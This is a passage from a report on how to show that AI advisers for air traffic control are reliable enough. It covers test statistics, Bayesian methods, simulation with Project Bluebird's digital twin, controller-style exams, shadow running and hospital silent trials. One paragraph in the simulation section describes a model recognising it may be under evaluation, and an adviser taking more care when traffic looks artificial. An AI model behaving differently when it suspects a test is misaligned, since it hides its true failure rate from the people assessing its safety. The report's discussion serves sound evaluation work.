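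Other evidence helps less than one might expect. If a company's development method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and every success rate was considered equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next system succeeds is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has about an 8% chance of missing its target. Companies can also have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine their outputs by vote. In experiments, this improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others.

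#### The replies

Critics of the 1993 papers rightly say that most systems don't need such extreme reliability. The software in the main protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed to fail on up to 1 in 1,000 demands, because the reactor also had a hard-wired backup. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) report in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software met this target. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 correct responses in a row would be enough for 95% confidence.

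Some systems can also be tested much faster than they run. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, testing to even their one-in-a-billion target takes 16 days. At one input an hour, it takes 32 years. They dismissed this approach as irrelevant to flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second. But the invented adviser makes only 20 suggestions an hour and has a far easier target. At a tenth of a second each, 60,000 trials take 100 minutes. The operator must then ask whether such artificial trials are realistic, which is the problem with all simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make much the same observation in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back over 20 years. Cheap computing had made very long tests possible, so the remaining doubt was now about the test equipment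 and whatever decides if an answer is right.

Daniels and Tudor also reply that nearly 30 years of aviation service show that meeting the DO-178 objectives is sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is extraordinarily good, but point out that this is an incomplete statistical argument. It would also need evidence that most systems achieved a rate of one failure in a billion hours, and that the standard was the reason. A good record after decades of use also doesn't show that anyone was justified in having such confidence before the first flight.

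The 1993 papers have held up well for targets of one in a billion, but they are a poor reason to give up on measuring an adviser with a target of 1 in 20,000. Other writers have said that Littlewood and Strigini set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate that testing can show, but the two deny this. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

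### Counting what was known before the test

The 3/*n* rule ignores everything the operator knew about the adviser before testing. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and is then updated with the test results. Few people can honestly state a complete prior, so analysts often pick a mathematically convenient curve. When a test produces no failures, or almost none, the shape of that curve can determine the conclusion.

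Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only the few statements that the evidence can support. The method then finds the least favourable prior that agrees with those statements and uses that one. Their main example is a self-driving car:

1. The company wants to claim that its car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused 1.09 per 100 million miles in the US in 2013.
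2. It designed the car to be 100 times safer than that. Before any road test, it is 90% confident that it succeeded.
3. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability on a car exactly 100 times safer than human drivers. It puts the other 10% on a car only just worse than they are, because a much worse car would soon give itself away.
4. After *n* miles without a death, each possibility's share is multiplied by its chance of surviving that long. With *g* for the goal and *p* for the human rate, the company's confidence in its claim is:

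   0.9 × (1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 × (1 − g)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ]

5. This reaches 95% at 69 million miles.

Under the 3/*n* rule the company would need 275 million miles, so the prior evidence reduces the driving by three-quarters. If the company had been only 10% confident beforehand, it would need 476 million miles, which is more than if it had ignored its prior knowledge. The company also can't use this method to claim that the car is better than its design goal, however far the car drives.

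Zhao and colleagues accept several kinds of evidence for the initial confidence. For instance, the car might have a simple safety system, with no learned parts, that stops it when something goes wrong. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional means and look up how often similar systems, verified the same way, later turned out to have faults. Simulated driving without failures can add to the initial confidence.

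The same calculation applies to the hypothetical adviser. Suppose its developer aims for one hazardous error in 200,000 suggestions, and the operator wants 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than the actual limit of 1 in 20,000.

| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Error-free suggestions needed | Days in one sector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 114,000 | 571 |
| 50% | 65,000 | 327 |
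| 90% | 17,000 | 83 |
| 3/*n* rule, with no prior | 60,000 | 300 |

Prior evidence shortens the test only if the operator is at least about 56% confident that the adviser is ten times better than required. At 90% confidence, it shortens the test considerably, to 83 days, but the operator was already at least 90% confident before the test began that the adviser met the required limit. The test raises that confidence only to 95%, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the original 90% was justified.

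That looks hard under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for development methods. An operator starting from no opinion would need all of eight earlier advisers to have met the same goal, since (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) is 90%. A developer with a new kind of adviser won't have that record. A conventional monitor that blocks dangerous suggestions would be a better source of confidence, though it wouldn't help with missing suggestions.

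#### After a failure

Earlier versions of the method could only handle tests without failures. Zhao and colleagues extended it to tests with failures, because self-driving cars sometimes crash. In one example, the company wants to claim a death rate of 0.412 per 100 million miles after one death. An ordinary calculation, equivalent to the 4.74/*n* rule, requires 1.15 billion miles. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% initial confidence.

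The increase is so large because the least favourable prior now puts the 90% on a nearly perfect car, with the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible (here, one death per million billion miles). Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so a single death moves nearly all the belief to the other possibility, a car just worse than the claim. This protects the public from a company that explains away a death as bad luck, but it also makes the requirement depend on a lowest possible rate that nobody can measure. If the assessor had set that rate at one death per million million miles, the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion miles.

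#### After a change

Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death and the company then updates its software. If everyone were certain that the new version was no worse, the old miles would count in full and no more miles would be needed. The new version needs another 19 million miles at 99% certainty and 170 million at 80%, which is far more than the first version needed.

The company's strong initial confidence applied to the old version. For the new one, it has only its 80% belief that the update did no harm, which leaves a 20% chance that the failure rate could be almost anything. The result therefore holds even though the company seems to know more than it did at the start. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

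Learned components make this worse because developers can't easily tell what retraining has changed. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that the whole system needs validating again after each retraining. A developer that retrains the hypothetical adviser every three months would collect about 18,000 suggestions on each version in one sector. That could be enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 6,000. To show a rate below 1 in 20,000, the developer would have to test in more sectors or justify counting results from earlier versions.

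### How the count can mislead

All the calculations so far treat suggestions as tosses of the same coin. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) sets out what this requires. The tester must define a trial with a clear start and one of two definite outcomes. Each trial must have the same chance of failure, unaffected by earlier trials. The results apply only where the conditions that can affect the outcome are the same as in the test.

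Ladkin was answering Daniels and Tudor, who describe a program that can't handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. They also describe a program that runs correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run because of a counter. Ladkin replies that neither example meets the conditions, because the date is an input that the test never varied properly, and the counter makes each run depend on the ones before it.

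Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but Daniels and Tudor have identified a practical problem. A tester has to know which conditions matter before checking that the trials cover them. It is easy to see afterwards that a leap year mattered, but even then it may not be obvious which conditions mattered to a neural network that takes in wind forecasts, flight plans and dozens of radar tracks.

#### Trials that aren't independent

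Suppose the adviser updates its suggestion as a conflict develops, and the log records five nearly identical suggestions per conflict. Errors will cluster within conflicts, so 6,000 suggestions contain only 1,200 separate trials, and the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 2,000. Testers can avoid overcounting by treating each conflict as one trial.

Running the adviser in many places at once causes a similar problem. Shadow running in all 32 of the London centre's sectors would produce 60,000 suggestions in under ten days. But those ten days might have only one kind of weather, and a faulty wind forecast would affect every sector. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies for an hour each isn't equivalent to running one copy for a million hours.

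#### A different operational profile

Suppose an adviser makes a hazardous error in 1 of every 250 suggestions during storms and 1 in 90,000 otherwise. If 10% of its suggestions are made during storms, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 2,400, eight times the limit. In a test of 60,000 suggestions made entirely in good weather, it would still have a 51% chance of making no hazardous errors. A longer test in good weather wouldn't reveal its failure rate in storms.

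Testers can report results for storms separately, but the 3/*n* rule then applies to the storm suggestions alone. At 20 a day, it would take 300 days to collect the 6,000 suggestions needed to show a limit of 1 in 2,000 for storms. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. Dong and colleagues' model is an attempt to do part of this for classifiers by replacing the old profile's weights with those for the new one, but it can't supply evidence about situations the tests never included.

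#### Errors that nobody notices

Reviewers have to judge whether each suggestion was hazardous. If they recognise only half of the hazardous errors, the bound doubles. Finding no hazardous errors in 60,000 suggestions then shows a rate below 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 20,000, and the operator would need 120,000 suggestions to show the lower rate. At two minutes each, reviewing 60,000 suggestions takes 2,000 hours, which is more than a year's work for one controller, and a tired reviewer will miss more errors. Butler and Finelli also complained that checking an answer from ordinary software often takes longer than producing it.

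An automatic checker is faster, but it may miss errors that come from data it shares with the adviser. The operator can estimate what share of errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors among the suggestions, as long as the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

#### Choosing what to count

Suppose the adviser makes two hazardous errors in 60,000 suggestions, and the developer excludes both because the weather was "unrepresentative". The reported bound is 1 in 20,000, but the correct one is about 1 in 9,500. Fixing the two faults doesn't justify the 1 in 20,000 bound either. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing with one that failed ten times while its developers fixed each fault. Neither has a known fault at the end, but only the first program's record justifies confidence in its next 10,000 hours.

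Less obvious choices have the same effect. A tester might plan for 6,000 suggestions, see one error, and then extend the test to 9,500, the length the 4.74/*n* rule gives for one error. This gives an adviser exactly at the limit of 1 in 2,000 a second way to pass, and raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. If the developer instead tests ten versions exactly at the limit and submits whichever one makes no errors, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The remedy is to write down the version, the test length and the counting rules before the test begins.

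### "Proven in use"

Suppliers sometimes cite a product's service history instead of running special tests. Several safety standards allow this "proven in use" argument, in which enough service without dangerous failures replaces some of the usual development evidence. Morikawa and Matsubara list it among five ways to fit learned components into existing standards, citing clauses in IEC 61508 and in the standards for cars and machinery. The argument appeals to suppliers of learned components because they have little conventional evidence to offer. In aviation, companies are pressing regulators to accept commercial and open-source software on the same grounds.

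A service record can show a low failure rate only under the same conditions as a planned test, and ordinary service rarely meets them. Suppose the supplier of the invented adviser tells a second control centre that its product has made 146,000 suggestions in two years without a hazardous error. By the 3/*n* rule, this would show a failure rate below about 1 in 49,000. The second centre should ask how many versions those two years cover. If the supplier retrained the model four times, at equal intervals, the current version has made only about 29,000 suggestions, enough to show a rate below about 1 in 9,700. The centre should also ask how the first centre found errors. Controllers who refuse a bad suggestion and carry on working may never report it, so the record may count only the errors that led to accidents.

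Even a complete record applies only to similar use. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket followed a different flight path, the software couldn't handle one of the resulting values, and the rocket was lost on its first flight in 1996. An en-route adviser from a centre with mostly level traffic might have similar trouble in a sector full of climbing aircraft.

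#### What Waymo's mileage could settle

Self-driving cars have far more exposure than any air traffic adviser. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Even if there had been no deaths in those road miles, the 3/*n* rule would only have shown a rate below 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Waymo has driven much further since then, but even 200 million miles without a death would only lower the bound to 1.5 per 100 million, still slightly above the human rate.

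The same mileage can be enough to compare rates of more common events. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers had a certain kind of minor crash once every 500,000 miles, or 40 times in 20 million miles. If the cars had 20 such crashes over that distance, the upper bound would be about 29, so the company could show that its cars did better. It couldn't infer that they also cause fewer deaths, because minor and fatal crashes may result from different mistakes.

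Zhao and colleagues also advise against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over from the car. The share of suggestions that air traffic controllers refuse is also unreliable evidence of safety, because it falls both when the adviser improves and when controllers stop checking. An operator would still be tempted to use it, since it is easy to count and gives thousands of data points within weeks.

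## What can simulation prove?

The 60,000 trials that the invented adviser needs would take 3,000 working hours in a live sector. Project Bluebird's digital twin simulates a single sector at about 50 times real speed, according to Pepper and colleagues, which would cut the time to 60 hours. Simulation also puts nobody at risk, and testers can create situations that a real sector might see once in ten years, such as two aircraft losing radio contact in the same thunderstorm. Errors are easier to spot than in a log of live suggestions, because the simulation can continue after each suggestion and show whether the aircraft end up too close.

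The resulting failure rate belongs to the simulated sector, though. It applies to the real one only as far as the two are alike.

### What a simulated trial assumes

Testers can only simulate situations that a person or program has included. In the Bluebird twin, someone still has to set up each radio failure or cabin decompression by hand. The team also uses language models to turn written prompts into traffic scenarios. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) point out in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that even when a model follows a prompt correctly, someone still has to find the prompts that produce traffic like that of a real day.

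A simulation can also include the right situations in the wrong proportions. Instructors fill training exercises with conflicts, so an adviser's error rate in them is a poor guide to its error rate in routine work.

Simulated aircraft have to climb, turn and descend as real ones do, and simulated pilots have to respond as slowly as real ones. Testing an adviser also requires a simulated controller, which is harder to make realistic. If the simulated controller accepts every suggestion, the trial tests only the software. If it is set to reject 90% of the bad suggestions, the testers have assumed how often real controllers would catch bad advice, which is what they most need to find out.

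Finally, the adviser has to behave in the simulator as it would in the control room, so the test has to use the same version, the same equipment and inputs of the same quality. Replays of past traffic can use wind data that meteorologists reconstructed afterwards, while a live system has only the forecast.

An adviser built from a general-purpose language model might also recognise that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. This doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result. But if an adviser took more care whenever traffic looked artificial, it would fail less often in simulation than in live use, and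 extra runs wouldn't correct the error. Replaying recorded traffic in exactly the format of the live feed would make it harder for the adviser to recognise the simulation.

### Making rare situations common

Most runs in an ordinary simulation involve easy traffic. Suppose the adviser handles everything correctly except when an aircraft loses radio contact partway through a climb. This situation accounts for 1 in 10,000 suggestions, and the adviser is dangerously wrong in a fifth of those cases, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 50,000. In 100,000 ordinary runs, a tester would expect to see two errors and would have a 14% chance of seeing none.

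With importance sampling, the tester simulates the rare situation far more often than it really occurs, then corrects for having done so:

1. The tester sets up 10,000 runs, and half of them involve a lost radio.
2. About 1,000 of those 5,000 runs end in a hazardous error.
3. Each error gets a weight, which is the situation's real share of suggestions divided by its simulated share: 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002.
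4. The estimated failure rate is 1,000 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

The random error in this estimate is only about 3%. Ordinary simulation would need around 55 million runs to do as well.

However, the weight comes from outside the simulation, so no number of runs would reveal a mistake in it. If lost radios really account for 1 in 1,000 suggestions, the true failure rate is 1 in 5,000.

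The adviser made no errors in the other 5,000 runs, but by the 3/*n* rule this only rules out failure rates above about 1 in 1,700 in ordinary traffic. The tester therefore can't yet claim an overall rate anywhere near 1 in 50,000. Showing that the rate in ordinary traffic is even that low would take another 145,000 runs without an error. Importance sampling saves runs only when testing for dangers the tester already knows about.

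### Looking for failures

Testers can use a search program to look for dangers that nobody has listed. In adaptive stress testing, this program controls everything in the simulation that the adviser doesn't, such as how late the pilots respond, how the wind shifts and how inaccurate the radar is. It scores points for bringing aircraft close together, and more points if the disturbances it used were likely. Over many attempts, it learns which combinations of disturbances are dangerous.

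Suppose one collision requires a pilot to respond late (1 time in 20) and the wind to shift soon afterwards (1 time in 50). If the two events are independent, they occur together 1 time in 1,000. Another collision requires a gust that occurs 1 time in 100,000. The search should favour the first collision because it is more likely in service. In 2015 Ritchie Lee and colleagues searched in this way for near-collisions in simulated encounters involving a prototype of ACAS X.

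If this kind of search causes 40 collisions in 1,000 attempts, the 4% measures how good the program is at causing collisions, not the failure rate. The failures it finds set a minimum for that rate. For example, if a combination that occurs in 1 in 1,000 encounters always ends in a collision, the failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000. But a search that finds no failures doesn't set a maximum, because the program may have looked in the wrong places. A single dangerous suggestion can be enough to hold back a release, provided a controller confirms that the simulated traffic could really occur.

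Bayesian safety validation, which Robert Moss and colleagues published in 2023, searches for failures and estimates their frequency. It could be used to test a neural network that looks for a runway in camera images. In a simplified example, each simulated approach is described by two numbers, the distance to the runway and the angle of descent, so every approach is a point on a map. After each batch of simulations, the method fits a statistical model that predicts where on the map the network fails and how uncertain each prediction is. It then simulates more approaches where the model is least certain, along the predicted border between success and failure, and inside the predicted failure region. Finally, it uses importance sampling to estimate a failure rate from the fitted model and the frequency of each kind of approach.

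Moss and colleagues demonstrated the method on simpler problems and on a runway-detection network. They reported more accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer simulations, and said the method was supplementing the FAA certification process for the learned parts of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

This is an advance when a few numbers can describe the system's situation. Describing fifteen aircraft in a sector takes at least 75 numbers, five for each aircraft's position, height, speed and heading. A small region of failures is much easier to miss in 75 dimensions than in two, and the estimated failure rate is only as accurate as the fitted map.

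### Project Bluebird's digital twin

The Bluebird twin covers the London Area Control Centre's airspace from 19,500 feet upwards. A user picks one or more sectors to simulate, and aircraft everywhere else follow their recorded or live paths. When an aircraft enters a simulated sector, the twin calculates how it flies instead.

The industry's standard model of climbs and descents, EUROCONTROL's BADA, produces a single profile for each type of aircraft. Real aircraft of the same type vary, partly because of their weight and their airline's procedures, which controllers usually don't know. The Bluebird team therefore added a learned component that adjusts BADA's speed, thrust and drag to match recorded flights. It can produce a different plausible path each time, and BADA's equations keep those paths physically possible. This makes the simulator more realistic, but the learned component needs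 its own evidence.

Pepper and colleagues compared the model's predictions with a week of real traffic from July 2019. They give results for the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in this airspace, during descent, the hardest phase of flight to model. The average error was 17 knots in airspeed, compared with 23 for BADA, and 566 feet a minute in rate of descent, compared with 1,009. The improvement is large, but an error of 566 feet a minute that lasted two minutes would put the simulated aircraft more than 1,000 feet above or below the real one, and the vertical separation minimum is 1,000 feet. Keane and colleagues give the training period as July to September 2019, so this comparison can't show how accurate the model is in winter weather or after changes in airline procedures since then.

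The team also checked whether the simulated descents vary as much as real ones. They compared the time a 737-800 takes to reach the bottom of its descent. Where the simulated and real distributions differ most, the share of aircraft that have finished descending differs by 15.8 percentage points. No regulator has yet said how large a gap is acceptable. The simulated speeds are also smoother than the real ones, which matters because an adviser is most likely to fail when an aircraft does something unusual.

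Controllers have helped find other faults. In early trials with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the layer above. Marc Thomas of NATS told Aerospace America that controllers sometimes object that an aircraft wouldn't have entered at a particular point, or that a sector is the wrong shape.

Some faults come from the data. The operational system often records the instruction "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft start descending before the real one did. The team corrects this by checking the radar record for when the pilot began to descend. When Keane and colleagues wrote their assurance case, the twin also couldn't represent holding patterns, and it treated an instruction to fly at a given speed "or greater" as one to fly at exactly that speed. They don't yet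 claim to have assured the twin for its intended use, training and testing agents, and a safety case for live operation would need much more.

### A controller's exam for software

The twin can also imitate the simulator at the NATS training college, which lets agents take an exam adapted from the one for trainee controllers. The imitation must be close enough to keep the conflicts in each exercise the same. College instructors suggested that this would probably hold if every aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically of its position in the college simulator.

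To check this, Carvell and colleagues took logs of 46 trainee exam runs and fed the same instructions into the twin. In the three exam exercises, 100%, 97.9% and 92.1% of aircraft stayed within both thresholds, and the team checked the rest by hand. Average errors were much smaller than the thresholds: about a quarter of a mile or less horizontally and under 40 feet vertically.

These percentages compare one simulator with another, so they don't measure how closely the twin matches real flights. The thresholds also apply to each aircraft separately, so if two aircraft were each 2.5 miles off in opposite directions, the gap between them would be wrong by 5 miles, the whole horizontal minimum. That error may be tolerable in an exam, where staff can check that each intended conflict is still there, but it is far too large for estimating a failure rate.

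The college course lasts five months and includes about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Agents can practise on these as often as their developers like. The exam consists of three more exercises of 30 minutes each, which the developers don't see beforehand. An instructor watches each run and writes a report that grades four competencies:

- Safety covers keeping aircraft apart, and making sure in advance that they will stay apart.
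- Controlling is the skill of instructing aircraft, for example by choosing suitable headings and timing climbs well.
- Planning means spotting conflicts early and preparing for later traffic.
- Coordination means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height.

A separate assessor reads the reports and marks each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent must be satisfactory in all four to pass. The human course includes two other competencies, communication and human factors, which the team left out because agents send instructions through software instead of speaking on the radio.

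An exam that relies on judgement is useful only if the judges agree. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Two measures of how similarly they ranked the runs were 0.59 and 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. This is far more agreement than chance would produce, and the instructors were as consistent about agents as about people. Two instructors could still mark the same run differently. The check also covered only the instructors' scores, not the final verdict, which a single assessor gave.

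#### The results

Two agents have taken the exam: Hawk, which follows experts' rules, and Falcon, the optimiser. Neither learned to control traffic from data, so their grades aren't evidence about learned advisers. The table shows which competencies the assessor found satisfactory.

| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
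| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hawk failed on safety even though no aircraft lost separation. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation. Controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. For example, a controller might climb an aircraft to 1,000 feet below crossing traffic and clear it higher only after the two have passed. If the radio fails, the aircraft levels off safely. An agent might instead clear the whole climb at once because it predicts the aircraft will pass 6 miles apart. That usually works, but a slow climb or an unexpected wind could bring them too close.

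Counting losses of separation alone would have missed this problem. Three exercises last 90 minutes in total, and by the 3/*n* rule, 90 minutes without a loss only rules out rates above two an hour. The assessor learned much more from the same exercises by looking at how Hawk kept the aircraft apart. This is especially important because, as Keane and colleagues note, aircraft in the college exercises fly without the unpredictable variation of real ones, so a plan with no margin for error can succeed every time in the exam.

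Hawk's improvement between January and August is encouraging, but its developers had revised it using the assessor's comments. If the second exam repeated the same three exercises, they were no longer completely hidden. Even a pass would only put an agent at the level expected of a student after five months, who still needs more training before getting a licence.

The exam also provides little evidence about advice, because Hawk and Falcon controlled the sector alone, with nobody accepting or refusing their instructions. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes two possible roles for such agents: controlling a sector while a person supervises, or recommending actions to a person who is controlling it. The details of any deployment remain undecided. For the advisory role, the exam can test whether an agent's ideas are sound,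 but testers would need other trials to find out what controllers do with them.

### Later agents and the planned live trial

Controllers have since watched both agents in simulation. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* that the controllers often thought the agents fell short of good controlling. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as a possible conflict because another was catching up with it at 12 knots, a speed at which closing a 5-mile gap takes 25 minutes. Hawk also kept another aircraft on an assigned heading when the controllers thought it should have returned to its own navigation. One controller described becoming more negative about an agent each time it failed to plan early. Results like these don't give a failure rate, but they are useful because people may ignore an adviser whose suggestions seem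 clumsy, even when it is right.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a newer agent that addresses Hawk's main weakness. Mallard is designed to simulate up to the next hour of traffic before it issues an instruction, and to reject any plan that fails when pilots respond late, the wind changes or radio contact is lost for 15 minutes. It is also rule-based, and it works only in airspace with fixed parallel lanes. So far it has been tested on a few simple exercises and has yet to take the full exam.

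Mallard uses the Bluebird twin to check its plans, and the exam will take place in the same twin. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that modelling errors would carry into Mallard's decisions. The exam might not reveal these errors, because an error that misled Mallard could also make its plan look safe to the examiners.

Bluebird also has a learned agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, that learned by trial and error in the simulator. The supervised live trial in the case study is hypothetical, and the agent is still in simulation. The published exam grades cover only Hawk and Falcon.

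Simulator error is a bigger problem for an agent like this, because it also trained in the simulator. Pepper and colleagues warn that if simulated aircraft always fly the same paths, an agent can learn those paths and do badly in real traffic. The case study raises a similar concern about data. The agent trained on clean, complete information, but a live feed can be late or have gaps, and the agent and the controller may both fail to notice.

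Outsiders can now test their own agents in *BluebirdATC*, Project Bluebird's open-source version of the twin, and the project is running a competition for agents that use it. This should help people find faults in the simulator as well as in the agents.

The project had planned a shadow trial for 2026, in which an agent would receive live traffic data and control copies of the aircraft inside the twin. No results had appeared by early December 2026. Even this trial would be partly a simulation, because the real aircraft would still follow the human controller's instructions. If the agent turned a copy left when the controller turned the real aircraft right, the copy would leave the real aircraft's path, and from then on the twin's model would determine what happened to it.

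### How simulator error limits the result

Suppose testers run the invented adviser through 6 million simulated suggestions and find no hazardous errors. By the 3/*n* rule, its failure rate in the simulator is below 1 in 2 million. Even if the simulator contains every situation in the right proportion, the rate in the real sector could be higher:

real failure rate ≤ failure rate in the simulator + rate at which the simulator hides errors

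The simulator misses an error when a suggestion that would be dangerous in real traffic turns out safely in simulation. This could happen because simulated aircraft climb more steadily than real ones. If it happens with 1 suggestion in 20,000, the missed errors alone are enough to reach the adviser's limit, and another 6 million runs wouldn't reveal them.

The operator could divide its limit of 1 in 20,000 equally between the two terms. It would then need 120,000 simulated suggestions without a hazardous error to cover the first. For the second, it would need to compare 120,000 simulated outcomes with what really happened and find no hidden errors. Each result would hold with 95% confidence, and both together with at least 90%. Simulation therefore still requires many real observations, but they test the simulator instead of the adviser.

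NATS has plenty of recorded flights, but those flights followed controllers' instructions. When the adviser suggests something different, no recording shows how it would have turned out. Testers can use the recordings to check whether the simulator correctly predicts how aircraft respond to one kind of instruction at a time, such as a 20-degree turn or a descent. They then have to argue that it also gets combinations of instructions right, including those that controllers usually avoid.

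Simulator error matters less when testers compare two systems. If two versions of the adviser are tested in the same simulated traffic, many of the simulator's faults affect both, so the difference between their failure rates can be more reliable than either rate alone. The risk ratio for ACAS X also benefits from this. But the errors cancel only if both systems depend on the faulty part of the simulator in the same way. If simulated pilots respond too quickly, a version that gives its advice late will look better than it should.

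Testers can also leave a margin, for example by counting any simulated gap of less than 7 miles as a failure when the real minimum is 5. The test would then miss a loss of horizontal separation only if the simulator overstated the gap by more than 2 miles. The margin protects against moderate errors in predicted flight paths, but it also means rejecting some good suggestions, and it doesn't help with situations that the simulator leaves out.

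## How should a release be staged, and when should it be reversed?

Live traffic includes situations that a simulator's builders didn't think of. The next step after simulation is therefore shadow running, in which the adviser processes live traffic but no one acts on its advice. Every later step puts the public at risk, so the operator should decide beforehand what would justify taking it and what would justify reversing it.

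### Shadow running, step by step

For the invented en-route adviser, a shadow run could work like this:

1. The adviser receives the same radar tracks, flight plans, instructions and wind forecasts as the control room, with the same delays and gaps.
2. It produces suggestions as usual, but they go to a log instead of the controller's screen.
3. The log stores each suggestion with its time, software version and inputs. It also stores what the controller did and where the aircraft went afterwards.
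4. A program picks out the disagreements, including conflicts that the controller solved while the adviser suggested nothing. Experienced controllers replay these and judge whether the adviser's output was hazardous.
5. The operator counts the hazardous errors and calculates an upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

Reviewing only the disagreements takes much less time. If the controller did something different in 30% of 60,000 cases, reviewers have 18,000 suggestions to check. At two minutes each, that takes 600 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for the full set. The agreements need less attention because the controller carried out the same instruction, so the log records the outcome and a program can check the distances. Reviewers should still look at a random sample of agreements, because an adviser trained on controllers' decisions may have learned their bad habits, and a risky instruction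 often causes no incident.

### What hidden advice can't show

Nobody acts on the hidden advice, so it never changes what happens. If the adviser suggests turning an aircraft left and the controller tells the pilot to climb instead, reviewers can only estimate how the turn would have gone, or simulate it, which brings back the simulator's errors.

A shadow run also doesn't test how the adviser handles the results of its own suggestions when the controller disagrees. If it suggests a left turn and the controller orders a climb, its next suggestion deals with the results of the climb. In live use, a series of slightly poor suggestions could gradually fill a sector with aircraft that have no room to manoeuvre. A shadow run wouldn't reveal this, because a competent controller keeps the traffic in order. Project Bluebird's planned trial, in which an agent would control simulated copies of live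 aircraft, would let such effects build up, but only inside the simulator.

Late advice is also hard to spot. If the controller solves a conflict at 10:02, the adviser has nothing left to suggest at 10:03, so no one can tell from the log whether its advice would have come in time.

Shadow running also provides no evidence about how people react, so it can measure the chance of a hazardous error but not the chance that a controller accepts one. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how British radiologists tested detection software with its output hidden from the staff treating patients. This removed the risk of automation bias but also meant they couldn't measure it. The results were still useful for choosing the software's settings and preparing a safety case. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials for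 learning how a model behaves in new conditions, but prospective trials, ideally randomised, for learning whether it helps patients.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals usually call shadow running a "silent trial". Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children had built a model to read ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predict which would need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a research team ran it on new patients from August to December 2020 without telling the clinicians its predictions.

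The team measured how well the model ranked kidneys that needed surgery above those that didn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.90 in offline tests but 0.50 in the silent trial, because it flagged every kidney as needing surgery. It therefore caught 100% of the real cases, above the team's target of 90%, so an operator that checked only for missed cases would have approved it even though it couldn't tell which kidneys needed surgery.

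The researchers first suspected that the score was low because the new patients were younger than those in the training data and more often had an obstructed right kidney. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and converting them raised the score to about 0.85. No clinician would have noticed this difference, and an offline test on the old files couldn't have revealed it.

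Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model on the combined old and new data and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidney examinations. The version that used only images scored 0.92. The team needed a second trial because they had used the first one to make fixes, so testing on the same patients again would not have been fair.

Few silent trials are this thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was wrong with the patients. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write some, wants the trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Making them mandatory seems right for tools that can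 harm patients, but a trial that recorded only technical scores would satisfy a rule that merely required a trial.

### Evidence for each situation

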